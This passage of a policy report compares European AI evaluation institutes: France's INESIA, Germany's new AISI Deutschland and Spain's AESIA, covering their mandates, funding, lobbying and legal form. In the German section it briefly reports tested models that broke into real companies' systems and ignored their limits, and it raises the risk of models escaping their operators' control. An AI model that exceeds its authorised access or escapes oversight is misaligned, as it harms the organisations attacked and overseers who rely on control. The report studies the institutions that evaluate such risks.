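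INESIA was less than two weeks old at the time, so one of its members had almost certainly written the 13,000 prompts before the institute was founded. This supports the decision to build on existing bodies, since a new institute could not have brought anything comparable to the summit. But the exercise is weak evidence of what INESIA itself can do, because France wrote the prompts while Britain ran them. Mistral Large was also an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so nobody had to ask a company for access.

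France also took part in the network's next exercise, published in July 2025, which focused on AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain again led those on cybersecurity.

### The programme for 2026 and 2027

INESIA presented its first roadmap about a year after its launch. Its members had already been working but, as LeMagIT noted, had not set out their main lines of work. The roadmap lists eleven projects in three thematic groups, with a further strand of work that supports all of them.

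The largest group helps regulators. In September 2025 the government named at least sixteen national authorities to enforce the AI Act in France, and INESIA is to give them tools for evaluating AI systems. Many of these authorities are short of technical staff. CNIL, the data protection authority, estimated that it would need 15 more posts in 2026 for its work under the Act, but the draft budget included none. A shared set of tests may be the only way for some of them to examine a product. The DGE also holds a quarterly meeting to update members on changes in how the Act applies.

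In another project in this group, ANSSI and PEReN will build an open-source library for testing programs that try to detect AI-generated text, images, sound or video. Viginum, the state service that watches for foreign interference online, will help. One likely user is Arcom, the broadcasting and online media regulator, which expected to supervise deepfakes under the AI Act.

The most concrete project is SEPIA, on the security of AI products, which ANSSI has led since 2025. It begins with a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems and defences against them. ANSSI, Inria and LNE then develop security evaluations and penetration tests, in which a tester tries to break into a product as an attacker would. Outside auditors will carry these out. France already evaluates ordinary software and smart cards in a similar way through licensed laboratories, which are taking part in SEPIA along with the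 defence ministry's AI agency. If SEPIA works, the state can examine many more products than four public bodies could test themselves.

The second group deals with frontier models. Its main project is to establish facts about systemic risks, those that could affect society as a whole. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have written their own methods for assessing these risks. Researchers and private testers, including the French company Giskard, assess some of them more neutrally, such as the manipulation of information. For the most serious, including offensive hacking and help with nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons, LeMagIT reports that outsiders generally have to rely on what the developers disclose.

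INESIA's members intend to provide a counterweight. They will select the most relevant research, list and assess ways to reduce the risks, and build test datasets. They plan to do the same for AI agents and may share the results with other institutes. These are sensible first steps, but most of them are desk work, and the roadmap as LeMagIT describes it includes no tests of unreleased models. A dataset that measures how much a model helps with biological weapons becomes a real counterweight only when somebody runs it on a model as capable as those causing concern, preferably with the safeguards switched off.

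The third group, on performance and reliability, will organise open competitions on specific evaluation tasks for French and foreign teams. The shared strand will follow the research literature, hold an annual scientific conference, build the software and hardware that the other projects need, and rank models and agents.

The roadmap sets no public dates for the most important results. LeMagIT called it vague about timing, but added that INESIA was no longer really late, because France had been slow to choose its regulators and the European Commission was seeking to postpone parts of the AI Act. That judgement was generous, because INESIA also exists to understand frontier models, and their developers were not waiting for the Act.

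### What INESIA costs

INESIA has no separate line in the tables of the Sénat's *L’essentiel sur… le projet de loi de finances pour 2026* (2025), a summary of the draft budget for the prime minister's services. The nearest heading, the coordination of security and defence, totals €431 million and covers much besides AI. The summary mentions INESIA once, as a promising initiative, in a passage that criticises the low planned investment in AI as a lack of ambition.

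The SGDSN's payments were to rise by €25 million in 2026, with 18 new posts. Another Sénat paper on the same budget gives the rise as €23 million, to a total of €318 million. Even if all 18 posts had gone to INESIA, it would have had less than a fifth of the British institute's technical staff. The senators link the increase to cybersecurity and foreign interference. ANSSI is taking on new duties under European rules for the security of companies and digital products, and Viginum is to gain three posts. Probably very few of the new posts are left for evaluating AI models.

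These papers cover only one part of the state. Inria, LNE, PEReN and the DGE get their money elsewhere, and each could assign staff to INESIA without reporting them separately. The closest thing to a published budget is the funding for Inria's new research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026) puts that funding at €13.5 million. The programme belongs to Inria and began only in autumn 2026. Even if Inria spent the whole sum in a year and counted it all towards INESIA, it would equal less than a fifth of the British institute's annual funding.

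INESIA's cost is therefore mostly the working time of staff whom other bodies already pay. This is cheap for the taxpayer, but nobody outside the government can tell how much evaluation the state is buying, or whether a member has moved its staff to other work.

The Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, examined the whole national AI strategy in *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025). It found that the state's spending records for the first phase, from 2018 to 2022, were incomplete. For the second phase, the government planned €1.1 billion, a third less than it had announced, and had used only 35% of it by the end of June 2025.

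### Strengths and weaknesses of the federated model

The main attraction of a federation is speed. A new public establishment needs a legal basis, a building, a budget and a staff, while INESIA needed an agreement between offices that already had ties. It also gained LNE's long experience in measurement and ANSSI's knowledge of real attacks, which a new institute could not quickly reproduce, though it might hire good machine learning engineers within a year. Germany's institute also began by drawing on existing agencies.

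INESIA has no legal personality, so it cannot employ anyone or sign a contract in its own name, and the disadvantages of this grow with time. Each recruit joins one of its members, on that member's pay scale and under its managers. This makes it hard for INESIA to start with a renowned technical head, as Bitkom advised the German government to do. Campus France and Indiplomacy name the offices in charge in their accounts of the launch, but no scientific director. France is not short of talent, with more than 4,000 researchers working on AI according to the Cour des comptes, but a researcher who wants to test frontier models for the French state has to work out which of four employers to apply to.

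Leadership is also divided between the SGDSN, which protects the country, and the DGE, which helps companies grow. These aims usually agree, and the government has always presented INESIA as supporting innovation. The two aims would conflict if INESIA's testers found a serious weakness in a model made by Mistral, the company on which France has placed most of its hopes. No public rule specifies which office would then decide whether to publish the finding. The Cour des comptes found that governance of the national strategy remained complex but also noted several cases of successful coordination, so a federation of this kind need not fail.

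INESIA's membership also affects its relations with developers. Parliament has been considering a bill that would impose cybersecurity duties on some 15,000 organisations. ANSSI would supervise them, and the most critical could be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. Clubic reported in October 2026 that deputies had added software publishers in committee, so companies that develop AI tools might be covered too. The National Assembly has not yet voted on the bill in full session. If it passes in that form, a laboratory that shows INESIA an unreleased model will be dealing with its own regulator, a discomfort that Pralle and colleagues foresaw in Germany.

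Sportisse has acknowledged that France still has much to do. At a press conference in autumn 2026, covered in Alliancy's *L’Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l’urgence*, he said that few experts had expected systemic risks to grow so fast. Asked which criteria France should use to judge a model, he referred to the international AI safety report led by Yoshua Bengio. He said the real question was how France could develop its own criteria, because developers become interested in talking to public scientists who have their own test benches. He wants closer relations with the companies, some of which refuse to share information such as a model's weights.

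Like Bitkom, he argues that competence earns access, but the British testers learned in September 2026 that access can also depend on Washington. His argument also fits poorly with the roadmap, which promises to release INESIA's datasets and test scripts as open source. Open tools suit regulators and small companies, but a frontier developer can run an open test itself, and may even train on it by accident, so it has little reason to bring a model to INESIA. The institute will probably need public tests for the sixteen regulators and private ones, like the 13,000 cyber prompts, for the laboratories.

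On 17 July 2026 France and Germany agreed in Bonn that INESIA and the new German institute, which opened the following month, would cooperate on evaluating the most advanced models and on supporting the AI Office. The declaration specifies no projects or funding. *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026), a report on the meeting in the French business magazine Alliancy, mistakenly called INESIA the "future" institute, although it was almost eighteen months old.

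## AISI Deutschland: the German institute

Germany opened its institute in Berlin on 31 August 2026. Its official name is AISI Deutschland, though most of the people who campaigned for it write DE-AISI. Like France, Germany began without a new legal body. The government asked two existing agencies, the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur, to form a "nucleus", and left the institute's permanent form to a second phase. Germans debated that form publicly and in some detail. Business associations, computer scientists, lawyers, state governments and a small Berlin think tank all made proposals, and several of them wanted an institute very like the British one.

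### From Seoul to the National Security Council

Between the Seoul Statement and the government's decision, several groups outside the government called for an institute. In March 2025 the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank, sent the Chancellery and three ministries a short paper asking for one. In October 2025 a group of researchers published a detailed concept for a German AI Safety Institute, or DAISI.

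Seven people wrote the concept, according to *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* by CERTAIN, a research centre for trustworthy AI. Kristian Kersting, Kevin Baum and Patrick Schramowski work at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), and the other four were from Oxford, Freiburg and CISPA, a research centre for information security. Baum, who is also on CERTAIN's board, worried that another centre would only fragment the field further. He wanted "a roof with interfaces", meaning a body that connects standards committees, frontier laboratories, German industry, universities, ministries and agencies such as the BSI. In February 2026 DFKI's chief executive, Antonio Krüger, also called for a national institute in DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published*, arguing that other major AI nations were a step ahead.

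Since Seoul, the wish to keep up with other countries had not been enough to make the German government act. That changed in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities. Wählisch recalls that Germans began to debate whether attackers could use it against the country's financial system. CERTAIN noted that the British institute was the only government body outside the United States involved in the model's release. German officials therefore had to learn from others what the model could do, and Bitkom complained that the government lacked a sufficiently detailed picture of frontier models.

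The National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, approved the institute on 8 June. Meyer and Neumann (2026), in *Faktor Mensch*, describe the council as a cabinet committee and the central place where the government forms its position on security questions that concern several ministries. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenlights an AI Safety Institute* reported that the institute would analyse the capabilities and risks of modern models, cooperate with similar bodies abroad and work on common standards. The goal was to assess how advanced models affect cybersecurity in Germany, a much smaller task than the DFKI researchers had in mind.

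Business welcomed the decision the next day. Susanne Dehmel, a member of Bitkom's management, said Germany was drawing level with Britain, the United States and France, which already had institutes (Bitkom, 2026). After the council's decision, Germany was still far behind Britain in staff and funding.

### KIRA and the lobbying for an institute

KIRA, the Zentrum für KI-Risiken und -Auswirkungen (centre for AI risks and impacts), is a gUG, a small limited company with charitable status. Its managing director is Daniel Privitera. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Privitera was special adviser to the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, during planning in the first half of 2025, and then a consultant to the writing team.

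KIRA joined the German parliament's register of lobbyists on 2 January 2024, and the disclosures the register requires show how small KIRA is. It received between €170,001 and €180,000 in donations in 2025, according to the Lobbyregister's *Kira* (2026). The GTR Foundation gave at least €110,000. Reinhard Wiesemann, a private donor, gave between €30,001 and €40,000, and the Mercator Stiftung, a foundation, between €10,001 and €20,000. KIRA received no public grants above €10,000. It spent about two thirds of what it received on lobbying, which occupied the equivalent of 2.25 full-time people. Bitkom, by comparison, has more than 2,300 member companies.

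The institute is one of three causes that KIRA has registered. While the EU was negotiating the AI Act, KIRA argued that the law should cover general-purpose models and that their providers, not only the firms that use them, should have transparency and evaluation duties. It then urged the German government to approve the December 2023 compromise, which contained such duties. In September 2025 it sent ministries and members of parliament a 31-page study on how Germany could expand its computing capacity for AI.

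On 17 March 2025, KIRA sent a three-page paper on the institute to the Chancellery, the foreign office, and the ministries for the economy and for digital affairs, all still under the outgoing government. KIRA asked for an independent scientific institute, without regulatory powers, that would recognise AI-enabled threats to national security early and advise the government on them. By June 2026 KIRA was also recommending that the institute be a federally owned limited company, be exempt from the rules on public pay, and eventually have access to classified information.

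Bitkom asked for the same three things in its position paper. Either one organisation had persuaded the other, or both were drawing on the same conversations in Berlin. The government received nearly identical proposals from a charity worried about AI risk and from the digital industry's main association, which made the proposal more useful to it.

AI companies also lobbied for an institute. Their German association, the KI Bundesverband, has a register entry dated 29 June, three weeks after the council's decision. According to the Lobbyregister's *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026), it wants an institute to prepare the country for cyberattacks made possible by AI, and wants Germany and Europe to build their own AI systems to detect and repel them. OpenAI registered its support for a German institute on 5 August 2026 and offered its experience from other countries, according to the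 Lobbyregister's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026). An AI company has reasons to want a testing body that cannot fine it, and a government with its own experts may also react more calmly to a new model.

The nonprofits probably contributed to the decision by having a design ready. KIRA made its proposal fifteen months before the council acted, and the researchers made theirs eight months before, but the government moved only after Mythos alarmed it. The council's decision then focused on cybersecurity, the subject of the alarm. KIRA does not claim in the register to have caused the decision. Nonprofits have continued their work since then, and the most thorough legal analysis of the institute, by Pralle and colleagues, comes from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation.

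### The contest for the site

Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken competed to host the institute, and some politicians and officials favoured Dresden or Bonn. Munich pointed to its technology companies and researchers, Darmstadt to its engineers and cybersecurity specialists, and Bonn to the headquarters of the BSI.

The Saarland campaigned hardest to host the institute. Saarbrücken has DFKI, CISPA, two Max Planck Institutes, a university with a strong computer science cluster, and branch offices of both agencies in the nucleus. Several of these institutions supported the bid in a letter. Minister-President Anke Rehlinger, a Social Democrat, offered financial help and suggested the state might pay the institute's rent for a time. The Christian Democrats, who are in opposition in the state but lead the federal government, also supported the bid.

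The German government has chosen Berlin for the institute's first phase. *Bundesregierung siedelt KI-Sicherheitsinstitut in Berlin an* (2026) reported the choice on 28 August, citing a Politico newsletter, and the government confirmed it three days later. The digital and interior ministries and the Chancellery all took part in the decision, and reportedly favoured Berlin because they wanted the institute close to the government. The location for the second phase is still open. Saarland's economy minister said that he would have preferred one decision for the whole institute, based only on merit, and that the state would try again.

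Pralle and colleagues favour Berlin for the second phase too. If the institute's main job is to advise ministers, its staff will often have to brief several ministries at short notice, sometimes with classified material. The government moved the headquarters of the foreign intelligence service from Pullach, near Munich, to Berlin for similar reasons. Berlin may also be the easiest of these cities to recruit for. However, choosing it would go against the German practice of spreading federal institutions around the country, which helps regions such as the Saarland replace declining industries. Pralle and colleagues consider that a legitimate aim but think it has little to do with where the institute would work best. The temporary choice may determine the permanent one anyway, because an institute that has spent two years recruiting rare specialists to Berlin would lose some of them by moving.

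### The nucleus

The institute is at first "virtual", meaning it uses the existing capacities of its two parent agencies, with the BSI responsible for security and the Bundesnetzagentur for safety. A digital ministry spokesperson reportedly said in early August that the nucleus was already working and that the ministry would expand it step by step. The launch on 31 August was therefore mostly an announcement, and dpa-AFX noted that there was no ceremony or even a photo call.

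According to the two ministries, the institute is to assess the opportunities and risks of AI models for Germany, strengthen the country's resilience, advise the federal government and work with "European and transatlantic partners" towards common standards. Interior minister Alexander Dobrindt said it would let Germany catch up internationally in AI. BSI president Claudia Plattner called its founding a milestone on the way to digital sovereignty, a phrase German politicians use for being less dependent on foreign technology.

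In dpa-AFX's account of the launch, neither minister introduced a director. At a Berlin conference on 23 September, a session on building the institute had one speaker from each parent agency: Daniela Brönstrup, vice-president of the Bundesnetzagentur, and Luise Kranich, a department head at the BSI. The AI & Data Summit and Quantum Summit's *Panel* (2026) lists only one other expert, Konstantin Sietzy, a deputy director of the British institute. Bitkom had advised the government to begin with a technical head, but it began with two agencies, so whoever takes that post later will inherit an arrangement that officials have already worked out.

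Safety and security overlap in practice, which makes the split between the agencies less clear than it is on paper. dpa-AFX pointed this out shortly after Anthropic and OpenAI admitted that models they were testing had broken into the computer systems of real companies. The BSI has an obvious claim to such cases, but why a model ignored its limits is a safety question, and the Bundesnetzagentur's work on AI has mostly been about helping firms sell compliant products. Bundesnetzagentur (2026) describes a regulatory sandbox, where small and medium-sized firms can develop and test AI systems under its guidance, and a service desk that explains the AI Act to companies and authorities. This work gives the agency little practice in testing whether a frontier model would escape its operators' control.

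The BSI has said that the institute will not carry out regulation or market surveillance. Both agencies keep their powers outside it, however, and Pralle and colleagues describe how this could deter developers. The Bundesnetzagentur, as the central German authority under the AI Act, can ask the European Commission to use its powers over providers of general-purpose models where this would help with market surveillance. A laboratory that let the institute test an unreleased model might fear that, if the testers found a weakness, its voluntary cooperation would lead to such a request.

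Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute could share only general findings about frontier risks with the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur, and keep confidential information about particular developers to itself. This would work for an institute with its own staff, but it is hard to see how it could work during the first phase, when the institute consists of those two agencies. A rule could forbid officials to use confidential information their colleagues had obtained, but a foreign laboratory could not check whether they obeyed it.

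Wählisch worries that the institute could find a serious threat and no one would be able to act on it. In September he asked which authority could require a company to correct the fault, when the BSI, the Bundesnetzagentur or the EU's AI Office would have to become involved, and when the public should be told. Without a formal procedure for acting on test results, the institute might produce impressive research that changes nothing. The nucleus has an advantage here because its warnings would hardly need to be passed on to reach those who can act.

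The government cannot fully satisfy both concerns, because developers may distrust any channel that lets a warning through. It could reduce the conflict by deciding in advance which findings are serious enough for the institute to pass on, and by telling developers before they hand over a model. Developers already accept that a hospital or an airline will report a dangerous fault, and are more likely to object to a rule they cannot predict.

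Germany will depend on other countries' tests while it builds up its own, and Pralle and colleagues note that until then its ability to foresee risks rests largely on what its partners are willing to share. They conclude from Germany's joint statements with France and Britain that the institute is to join the international network. The ministry said in August that it was already in contact with the French and British institutes and with the AI Office. The BSI could not yet offer much in return on frontier models, because by late October it had spoken to Anthropic about Mythos but had not tested the model.

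### A narrow mandate or a wide one

Bitkom wants the institute to limit itself to research and situation reports on frontier models. It lists four dangers for the institute to study: offensive hacking, misuse for weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, and mass manipulation. The reports would go regularly to the Chancellery, the National Security Council and the ministries concerned. The institute would also run controlled, reproducible tests on models and look for better safeguards.

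Bitkom says the institute should not work on labour law, consumer protection, data protection or AI ethics, because other bodies deal with them. It also excludes German competitiveness and the building of data centres. Bitkom calls this mission discipline and expects it to protect the institute from politicians who want to use its reputation for their own purposes.

The DFKI researchers would give the institute a much wider remit. Wählisch reports that it would cover privacy, ethics and human oversight of AI as well as the risks of advanced models, and would study the systems that employers, hospitals, public offices and the police use. As Wählisch sees it, Bitkom wants a specialist laboratory for threats from frontier models, while the researchers want a public institution that examines how AI affects people and institutions throughout society.

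Many Germans will apply for a job through software that ranks applicants, or have an AI system read their scans, while few will ever encounter an AI-designed pathogen. The same general-purpose models increasingly run inside these products, so a team that understood the models would have something useful to say about the products. Bitkom also has an interest in the outcome, because its members include nearly all the large global technology companies, and labour and data protection law constrain many of them. Those companies would benefit from a well-funded institute that took no position on either subject.

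Still, the narrow mandate makes more sense for the institute's first years. Data protection authorities and labour courts already have legal powers that the institute will never have. Pralle and colleagues also expect that the institute would lose access to models if its remit were unclear. The institute could still help connect existing bodies, as the DFKI researchers would like, by sharing its expertise with a labour or health authority without taking over that authority's subject.

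On 9 June the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, asked for a close link between research and practice, so that the institute's methods would be used to inspect ordinary AI systems. It said its members were already developing such methods in a joint laboratory, the TÜV AI.Lab. Because inspection is the members' business, they would be among the main users of the institute's methods.

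The government has gradually moved towards a wider mandate for the institute. In June the National Security Council spoke mainly of cybersecurity, and the division of work between the two agencies then added safety. Parliamentary State Secretary Thomas Jarzombek indicated that the institute would grow and cover more subjects, and the digital ministry confirmed that both changes would come in the second phase. The announcement of 31 August gave the institute the tasks of assessing opportunities as well as risks and of passing security-relevant findings on to business and civil society. Bitkom might welcome the sharing of findings, but assessing opportunities comes close to the competitiveness work that it wanted other offices to do. None of these additions came with a published budget.

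The institute also needs a definition of which models to study. It could adopt the AI Act's category for the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", but Pralle and colleagues think this would leave out too much. A genome language model, which learns patterns in DNA the way a chatbot learns patterns in text, is too specialised to count as general-purpose, yet it might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. They recommend a definition that does not depend on today's model designs or on whether a company keeps its model secret. They also acknowledge that a definition based on what models can do might stretch the institute too far, since many programs can do something dangerous.

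### The case for a company

KIRA and Bitkom want the federal government to establish the institute as a GmbH, the ordinary German form of limited company, wholly owned by the government. Pralle and colleagues call this a promising option. Lawyers call such an arrangement a formal privatisation, in which the task remains with the state and only the organisation that carries it out changes.

Pay is the main reason. Digital minister Karsten Wildberger has promised "top expertise from world-class experts", but such people could also work at laboratories in San Francisco or London. The payroll company Rise, cited by Pralle and colleagues, found that pay for specialists in AI safety and alignment had risen by 45% since 2023. German federal agencies pay according to the public sector's collective agreements. A company need not follow these, but the *Besserstellungsverbot* forbids bodies that depend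 on federal money to pay their staff more than comparable federal employees. To pay more, the institute would therefore need both a new legal form and an exemption from this rule.

SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, is a precedent. It is a GmbH that finances risky technical projects, and a 2023 law lets it decide for itself to pay above the normal scales when compelling reasons require it. Parliament accepted that an employer in a competitive field must make binding offers quickly and cannot wait for a ministry to approve each contract.

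The law on SPRIND also loosens the annual budget rules. Federal bodies normally return money they have not spent by December to the treasury, but SPRIND may manage 30% of its yearly federal allocation itself, so it can carry funds into the next year and move them between projects within the approved purposes. This would matter to a testing institute, because a new model can change its priorities within weeks. A plan for computing time made eighteen months earlier would probably be wrong by the time the testers needed it.

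Pralle and colleagues note that becoming a company does not by itself bring higher pay or a flexible budget. SPRIND has both because of a special law, the *SPRIND-Freiheitsgesetz* (freedom act), whose name suggests that being a GmbH had not given the agency enough freedom. Bitkom therefore asks for a quick cabinet decision to found the company, followed by a law to exempt it. Until that law took effect, the institute would be a company with the pay levels of a public authority.

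Pralle and colleagues also leave open whether an institution under public law could obtain the same freedoms. A GmbH may well be the easiest way around German pay rules, but the British institute that German advocates want to copy suggests that a company might not be necessary. It is part of a ministry, yet it pays more competitively than the rest of the British civil service and has recruited top researchers.

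A GmbH would be only partly independent. It could recruit and buy computing time without asking a ministry each time, and its staff would be separate from the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur, which may matter most to developers. But the government, as the only shareholder, would appoint the executive director, could issue instructions and would have extensive rights to information. Pralle and colleagues welcome this control because it keeps the company democratically accountable. Wählisch is more concerned about the findings, and wants stable funding, open research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient results, so that a change of government cannot quickly redirect the institute, as happened in the United States. The founders could write these guarantees into the law or the company's articles, but a GmbH does not include them automatically.

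The National Security Council created the institute to assess threats to the country, and some of the relevant evidence will come from intelligence services. Both KIRA and Bitkom treat access to classified information as a later step, and Bitkom thinks it would require a law. The BSI presumably has better access because it is a federal security authority, so the institute could lose some access to state secrets by moving from the nucleus to a separate company, while gaining access to company secrets.

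The government has taken no position on any of this. It told parliament in July 2026 that it could not yet give details of the institute's long-term legal structure.

### Money and parliament

Bitkom asks for at least €100 million over the first two years and then a long-term guarantee of at least €75 million a year. It based the annual figure on the British institute's budget, which it converts to just over €76 million. Other German proposals start at €60 million a year. The money would pay for competitive salaries and the secure computing facilities that testers need before a developer will trust them with an unreleased model.

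Bitkom attached an unusual condition to its demand, that the government release the money in stages and only as the institute succeeds in hiring people with an outstanding technical reputation. This would prevent the institute from filling a hundred posts with whoever was available. But the first recruits would have to join before most of the money was there, which is a lot to ask of somebody with an offer from a laboratory. Bitkom therefore calls for political support at the highest level, and points out that the British prime minister of the time personally helped to recruit the first leading researchers in Britain.

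In October, more than four months after the decision and two months after the launch, the government told parliament that it had no concrete plans yet for the institute's long-term organisation, staffing or financing, and that it would build the institute up step by step, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026). Building in stages is reasonable for a new institution, and it lets the government settle the mandate before promising a budget. But the institute cannot recruit the people everyone agrees it needs to succeed unless it can offer them a salary and a contract that lasts beyond the next budget.

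In the same week, mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung* reported that the government would spend up to €250 million on "secure AI". That sum is the ceiling for a framework contract under which the government can buy secure AI platform services. The report lists the institute's expansion as a separate measure and gives no figure for it.

The 2027 budget does not clarify the institute's prospects. The draft that parliament first debated on 8 September gave the digital ministry €1.44 billion in the core budget, €84.6 million more than in 2026, according to the Bundestag's *Mehr Geld für digitalpolitische Vorhaben* (2026). Bitkom's €75 million would take up about 5% of that €1.44 billion, or nearly all of the increase. The ministry also manages €3.75 billion from a special fund, most of which goes to broadband networks. By November the ministry's share of the core budget had grown to €1.52 billion. Only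 three of the more than 80 items in it have AI in their titles, and the government finances much of its AI work from items that also serve other purposes. Those items could include money for the institute and for the staff whom the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur assign to it, so nobody outside the government can say how much Germany is spending on the institute. Outsiders cannot tell how much France spends on INESIA either.

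The opposition Greens pressed the government to act with a motion that the Bundestag first debated on 13 November. They want the government to turn the institute into a capable and independent testing body and to give the BSI more staff, money and equipment. Much of the motion is about rules for developers. The Bundestag's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026) lists binding safety requirements for autonomous systems and for AI that improves itself or other AI, a study of how to shut such systems down in an emergency, compulsory investigation of serious incidents, and liability for providers and their executives.

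The Greens want both a strong institute and strong rules, while Bitkom wants the institute kept as far from regulation as possible. The two positions are compatible if the institute does the testing and other bodies enforce the rules, which is how the government has described the division so far. The Bundestag referred the motion to its committees, with the committee for digital affairs in the lead. Governing parties in Germany rarely adopt opposition motions, so the main effect of this one may be to make the coalition explain its plans for the institute in committee.

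## Spain's supervisory agency and the Dutch position

Neither Spain nor the Netherlands had an evaluation institute in operation by early December 2026. Spain set up a regulator first, and in September its government announced that it would create an institute within that regulator. The Dutch government has divided the work among existing regulators and research bodies, and said in November that it was exploring whether to found an institute.

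### How Spain created AESIA

The Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA) is a separate legal entity, unlike the French and German institutes. Spain needs a law to create a state agency, and parliament provided for this one in December 2022, in an act to promote start-up companies. The government approved the agency's statute by royal decree in August 2023. The statute, published in the official gazette (BOE, 2023), gives AESIA its own legal personality, assets and management autonomy, and allows it to exercise administrative powers. It can therefore hire people and issue binding decisions in its own name.

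Creating the agency also fulfilled a commitment in Spain's recovery plan, a programme of investments and reforms. This helps to explain why Spain set it up so early, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, which the agency would enforce.

The agency did not begin its activities until June 2024, about a week after the government appointed its first director general, according to Teinteresa's *España constituye el Consejo Asesor Internacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024). It officially opened in A Coruña, in Galicia, on 14 February 2025, the month in which the AI Act's first bans took effect. In La Nueva España's *Un faro para una IA al servicio de la ciudadanía* (2026), an article for the agency's anniversary, AESIA defends its location as a commitment to territorial cohesion, an argument the Saarland's supporters could also make in Germany. It adds that skilled professionals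 have returned to Spain to work at the agency.

AESIA had 35 employees in February 2026 and expected to have 50 by the end of the year. Alberto Gago, its director since December 2025, gave these figures in El País' *Alberto Gago, director de la Aesia* (2026). AESIA's employees include economists, sociologists, philologists and lawyers as well as engineers. The British institute has more than twice as many technical staff as AESIA has employees.

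Much of AESIA's work so far has been advice. It helped run a regulatory sandbox for companies' AI systems, which produced 16 practical guides. By October 2026 it had answered more than 1,200 queries about AI and the new rules, up from 700 in February, and was advising more than ten countries, according to Europa Press' *AESIA reafirma su compromiso*.

### A scholarship program and a hacking test

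The AI Act treats many systems used in education as high-risk and requires good data, risk management, human oversight and transparency. If a university buys software that decides which students receive scholarships, a regulator such as AESIA checks whether the product meets those requirements. The same requirements apply whether the software contains one of the world's most capable models or a simple formula, because the law regulates the software's effects on students.

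AESIA cannot yet make such checks. In February Gago said the EU was still negotiating when the rules for high-risk systems should apply, and that the start might be delayed to December 2027. For now the agency enforces the Act's bans on practices such as social scoring and manipulation. Since August 2025 it has been able to impose fines of up to €35 million, according to El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026).

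Gago says AESIA has monitored thousands of systems and is certain that no banned one is on the Spanish market. The agency finds systems through complaints, press reports, questions to suppliers and an automatic sweep of every sector. These methods should catch a product that a company advertises, but they are less likely to catch one that an employer quietly uses on its own staff, unless somebody complains. Gago's certainty therefore seems excessive.

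The agency also does some technical testing. In May 2026 it was preparing tests for the EU's legal investigation into deepfakes and Grok, an AI assistant already in use on the social network X.

The British institute does a different kind of testing. In December 2026 it announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed its hardest cyberattack exercise, a simulated company network that had taken five months to design. The second model needed just over five hours and no human help. Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática* adds that the network had no human defenders and that the testers had removed the protections that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. The result therefore measures the models' ability and does not predict what an ordinary user could do against a well-guarded company.

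AESIA would have had no reason to open a case, because a model's attack on a fictional company breaks no law. The British testers could not have told the university whether its scholarship program was legal, or ordered OpenAI to change anything. A government that has only a regulator can punish companies for bad products but may learn of a dangerous new AI capability from press reports.

### An institute inside the regulator

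Spain's government wants to fill this gap with an AI security institute within AESIA. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez presented it on 21 September 2026 as part of IA360. La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez anuncia el Plan IA360* (2026) describes the plan as a programme of measures for the next twelve months. The institute is to evaluate advanced models before and after release, develop methods and tools for doing so, and respond to incidents.

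The institute has no budget of its own. El Español's *IA360* (2026) contrasts this with the €300 million that the same plan assigns to a "shield" to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks by advanced AI. The two are not fully comparable, because the shield is a large purchase of technology and an institute mostly needs people. But AI specialists are expensive, and the government admits that they are scarce. According to Infobae's *El Gobierno abrirá en octubre la negociación social del plan 'IA360'* (2026), the plan ranks Spain 25th of 32 countries for its density of AI specialists.

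Toni Llorente, who directs work on European AI governance at the nonprofit The Future Society, welcomed the idea but called it a little naive to think Spain could evaluate every kind of risk in depth. Llorente would like Europe's institutes to work as a federation in which each specialises in certain risks, and sees a danger that the Spanish institute will clash with the EU AI Office. Llorente thinks success depends largely on talent, capital and the trust of the companies that make the models.

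Developers' trust may be the hardest of these to obtain. The institute needs a developer's consent to test a model before release, and it would belong to an agency that can fine companies. The evaluators and inspectors would share an employer and a director unless the government separates them by rule, so developers may have the same doubts as in Germany. The AI Office, not AESIA, supervises the makers of general-purpose models, which should reassure them a little. But many of those companies also sell finished products such as chatbots, where a weakness the testers found could interest the inspectors.

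The arrangement also has advantages. AESIA already has legal personality, a building, a director and a place in the AI Office's working groups, so the institute would not have to spend its first year acquiring them. A warning about a product on sale would also reach someone with the power to act on it, which Wählisch fears may not happen in Germany.

Spain obtained access to Claude Mythos Preview, the hacking-capable model that alarmed the German government, without having an institute. In June 2026 Anthropic included the country in Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use the model. The Spanish digital ministry presented this as evidence of Spain's influence and as a response to its request to the company, according to Europa Press' *El Gobierno destaca la influencia de España en el debate* (2026). Almost five months later Germany's BSI had still not tested Mythos.

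Spain's success is smaller than the ministry suggested. Glasswing's members use the model to look for flaws in their own software, and had found more than 10,000 serious ones by June. This work is valuable for defence, but a government cannot learn from it how dangerous the model would be in an attacker's hands or how well its safeguards work. Anthropic chose the members because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, which has little to do with their skill as evaluators.

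### Spanish-language nonprofits

Spain has no private organisation as prominent in AI policy as CeSIA is in France. The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Spanish-language nonprofit, has worked on AI and other global risks.

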